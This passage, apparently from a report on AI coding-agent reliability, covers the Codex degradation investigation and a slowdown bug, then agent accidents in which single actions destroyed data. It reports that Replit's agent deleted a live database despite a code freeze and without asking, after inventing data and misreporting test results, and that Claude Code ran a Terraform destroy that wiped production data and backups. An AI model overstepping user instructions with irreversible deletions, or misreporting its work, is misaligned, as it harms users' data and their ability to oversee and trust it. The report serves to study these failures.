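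OpenAI's Codex is a less clear-cut case. Public complaints increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15, 2025, although neither the company's own use nor its main product figures showed a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the investigation that followed. The Codex team improved the `/feedback` command so that engineers could trace a report to the exact hardware involved, and began sorting through more than 100 issues a day. A separate squad spent a week proposing and testing possible causes.

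They found several smaller faults but no single large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and data on whether users kept using Codex also gave this finding some support. Long conversations lost accuracy each time the tool summarised them to save space. Another bug made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

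Some users correctly reported a problem but misidentified its cause. They said that tasks took longer, although OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved. In a few of the reported sessions, engineers saw the model retrying tasks and allowing more time for each attempt. Users were also connecting more external tools to Codex, which performed better with simple setups in OpenAI's tests, so the added tools may have caused part of the decline.

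The investigation also missed a real bug, which an outside developer using the name johnzfitch describes in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. A security routine released on October 1 removed settings that tell programs where to find shared code libraries. For some users who did scientific computing or used graphics processors, programs started by Codex then switched to much slower methods without showing an error message. In the developer's test, one calculation took 2.71 seconds with the bug and 0.239 seconds without it. Measurements of the model's response time would not detect the slowdown because it happened in programs on users' own machines.

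This bug can't explain how the wave began, because the complaints started about two weeks before its release. But it shows that a fault can exist even when no large fault has been found. The bug stayed in Codex for 100 days. johnzfitch found the cause by linking a cluster of reports about missing settings to the change that introduced the problem. He filed an issue with a reproducible test on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

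At both companies, specific reports were far more useful than general ones. A complaint that an agent has become worse gives engineers nothing to test, even if thousands of people make it. A session identifier or a reproducible failure lets them check one cause directly. The number of complaints helps engineers decide when to investigate, but a few specific reports are more likely to reveal what went wrong.

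These cases can't establish how often a wave of complaints reflects a real fault. Companies have more reason to publish an explanation when they have found something to fix, and nobody has a complete list of the complaint waves that faded without an explanation.

### Accidents caused by a single action

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his own account, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. He had told it to make no further changes without his permission.

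Before the deletion, Lemkin had complained that the agent invented data and misreported test results. These complaints were a weak warning, since many sessions contain similar ones and very few end in a deletion. A cautious user might still have kept the agent away from live data because of them. Lemkin had also told the agent to freeze the code, a more direct objection, but nothing in the tool enforced the freeze. He could not reject the deletion command, because the agent ran it without asking.

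Lemkin later recovered the data with Replit's rollback feature, which, unlike Claude Code's checkpoints, covered the database. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, a safeguard that works even if the user doesn't notice anything wrong.

An accident in early 2026 had a clearer warning. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud systems based on a stored record of what exists. The record was missing because Grigorev had changed computers, so Terraform started creating duplicates. Grigorev noticed and stopped the process.

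He then asked Claude to remove the duplicates and supplied the old record. Claude ran the Terraform command that destroys everything in the record, which included the live course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups. Amazon restored the data about a day later.

Grigorev's interruption came before the harm and concerned the same confusion about which systems existed. With hindsight, it was a good reason to stop and check the record by hand. He also had a chance to prevent the deletion but did not notice the error. He later wrote that he had seen Claude propose the command and found its reasoning sensible.

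Interrupting the agent can itself cause data loss. Tibo reports that Codex sometimes deleted and recreated a file when it couldn't edit it in the usual way. If the user stopped it between the two steps, the file was lost. The log would show an interruption followed by lost data, and an analyst could easily mistake the interruption for a warning of the loss when it was the cause.

A person who has already suffered an accident may be better prepared for the next one. The developer in Tang and colleagues' study stopped the agent from deleting the user accounts a second time, but had no warning before the first deletion.

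Users have thousands of chances to object to gradual faults, such as those in Claude Code, so a vendor can act even if most users miss the faults or blame themselves. If an agent accidentally deletes data, one user may have only a few seconds to object, and the data are gone before there are enough complaints to count.

A vendor may still get a warning that an individual user doesn't, because it can see near misses across all its customers. If users refuse dangerous commands about as often as the testers in Anthropic's experiment, 1,000 proposals to destroy live systems would produce about 136 refusals, some of which could come before the first serious accident. To find them among the many refusals of harmless commands, the vendor would have to sort refusals by what the command would have done and investigate the worst, even if there are only a handful and the overall rejection rate hasn't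 changed.
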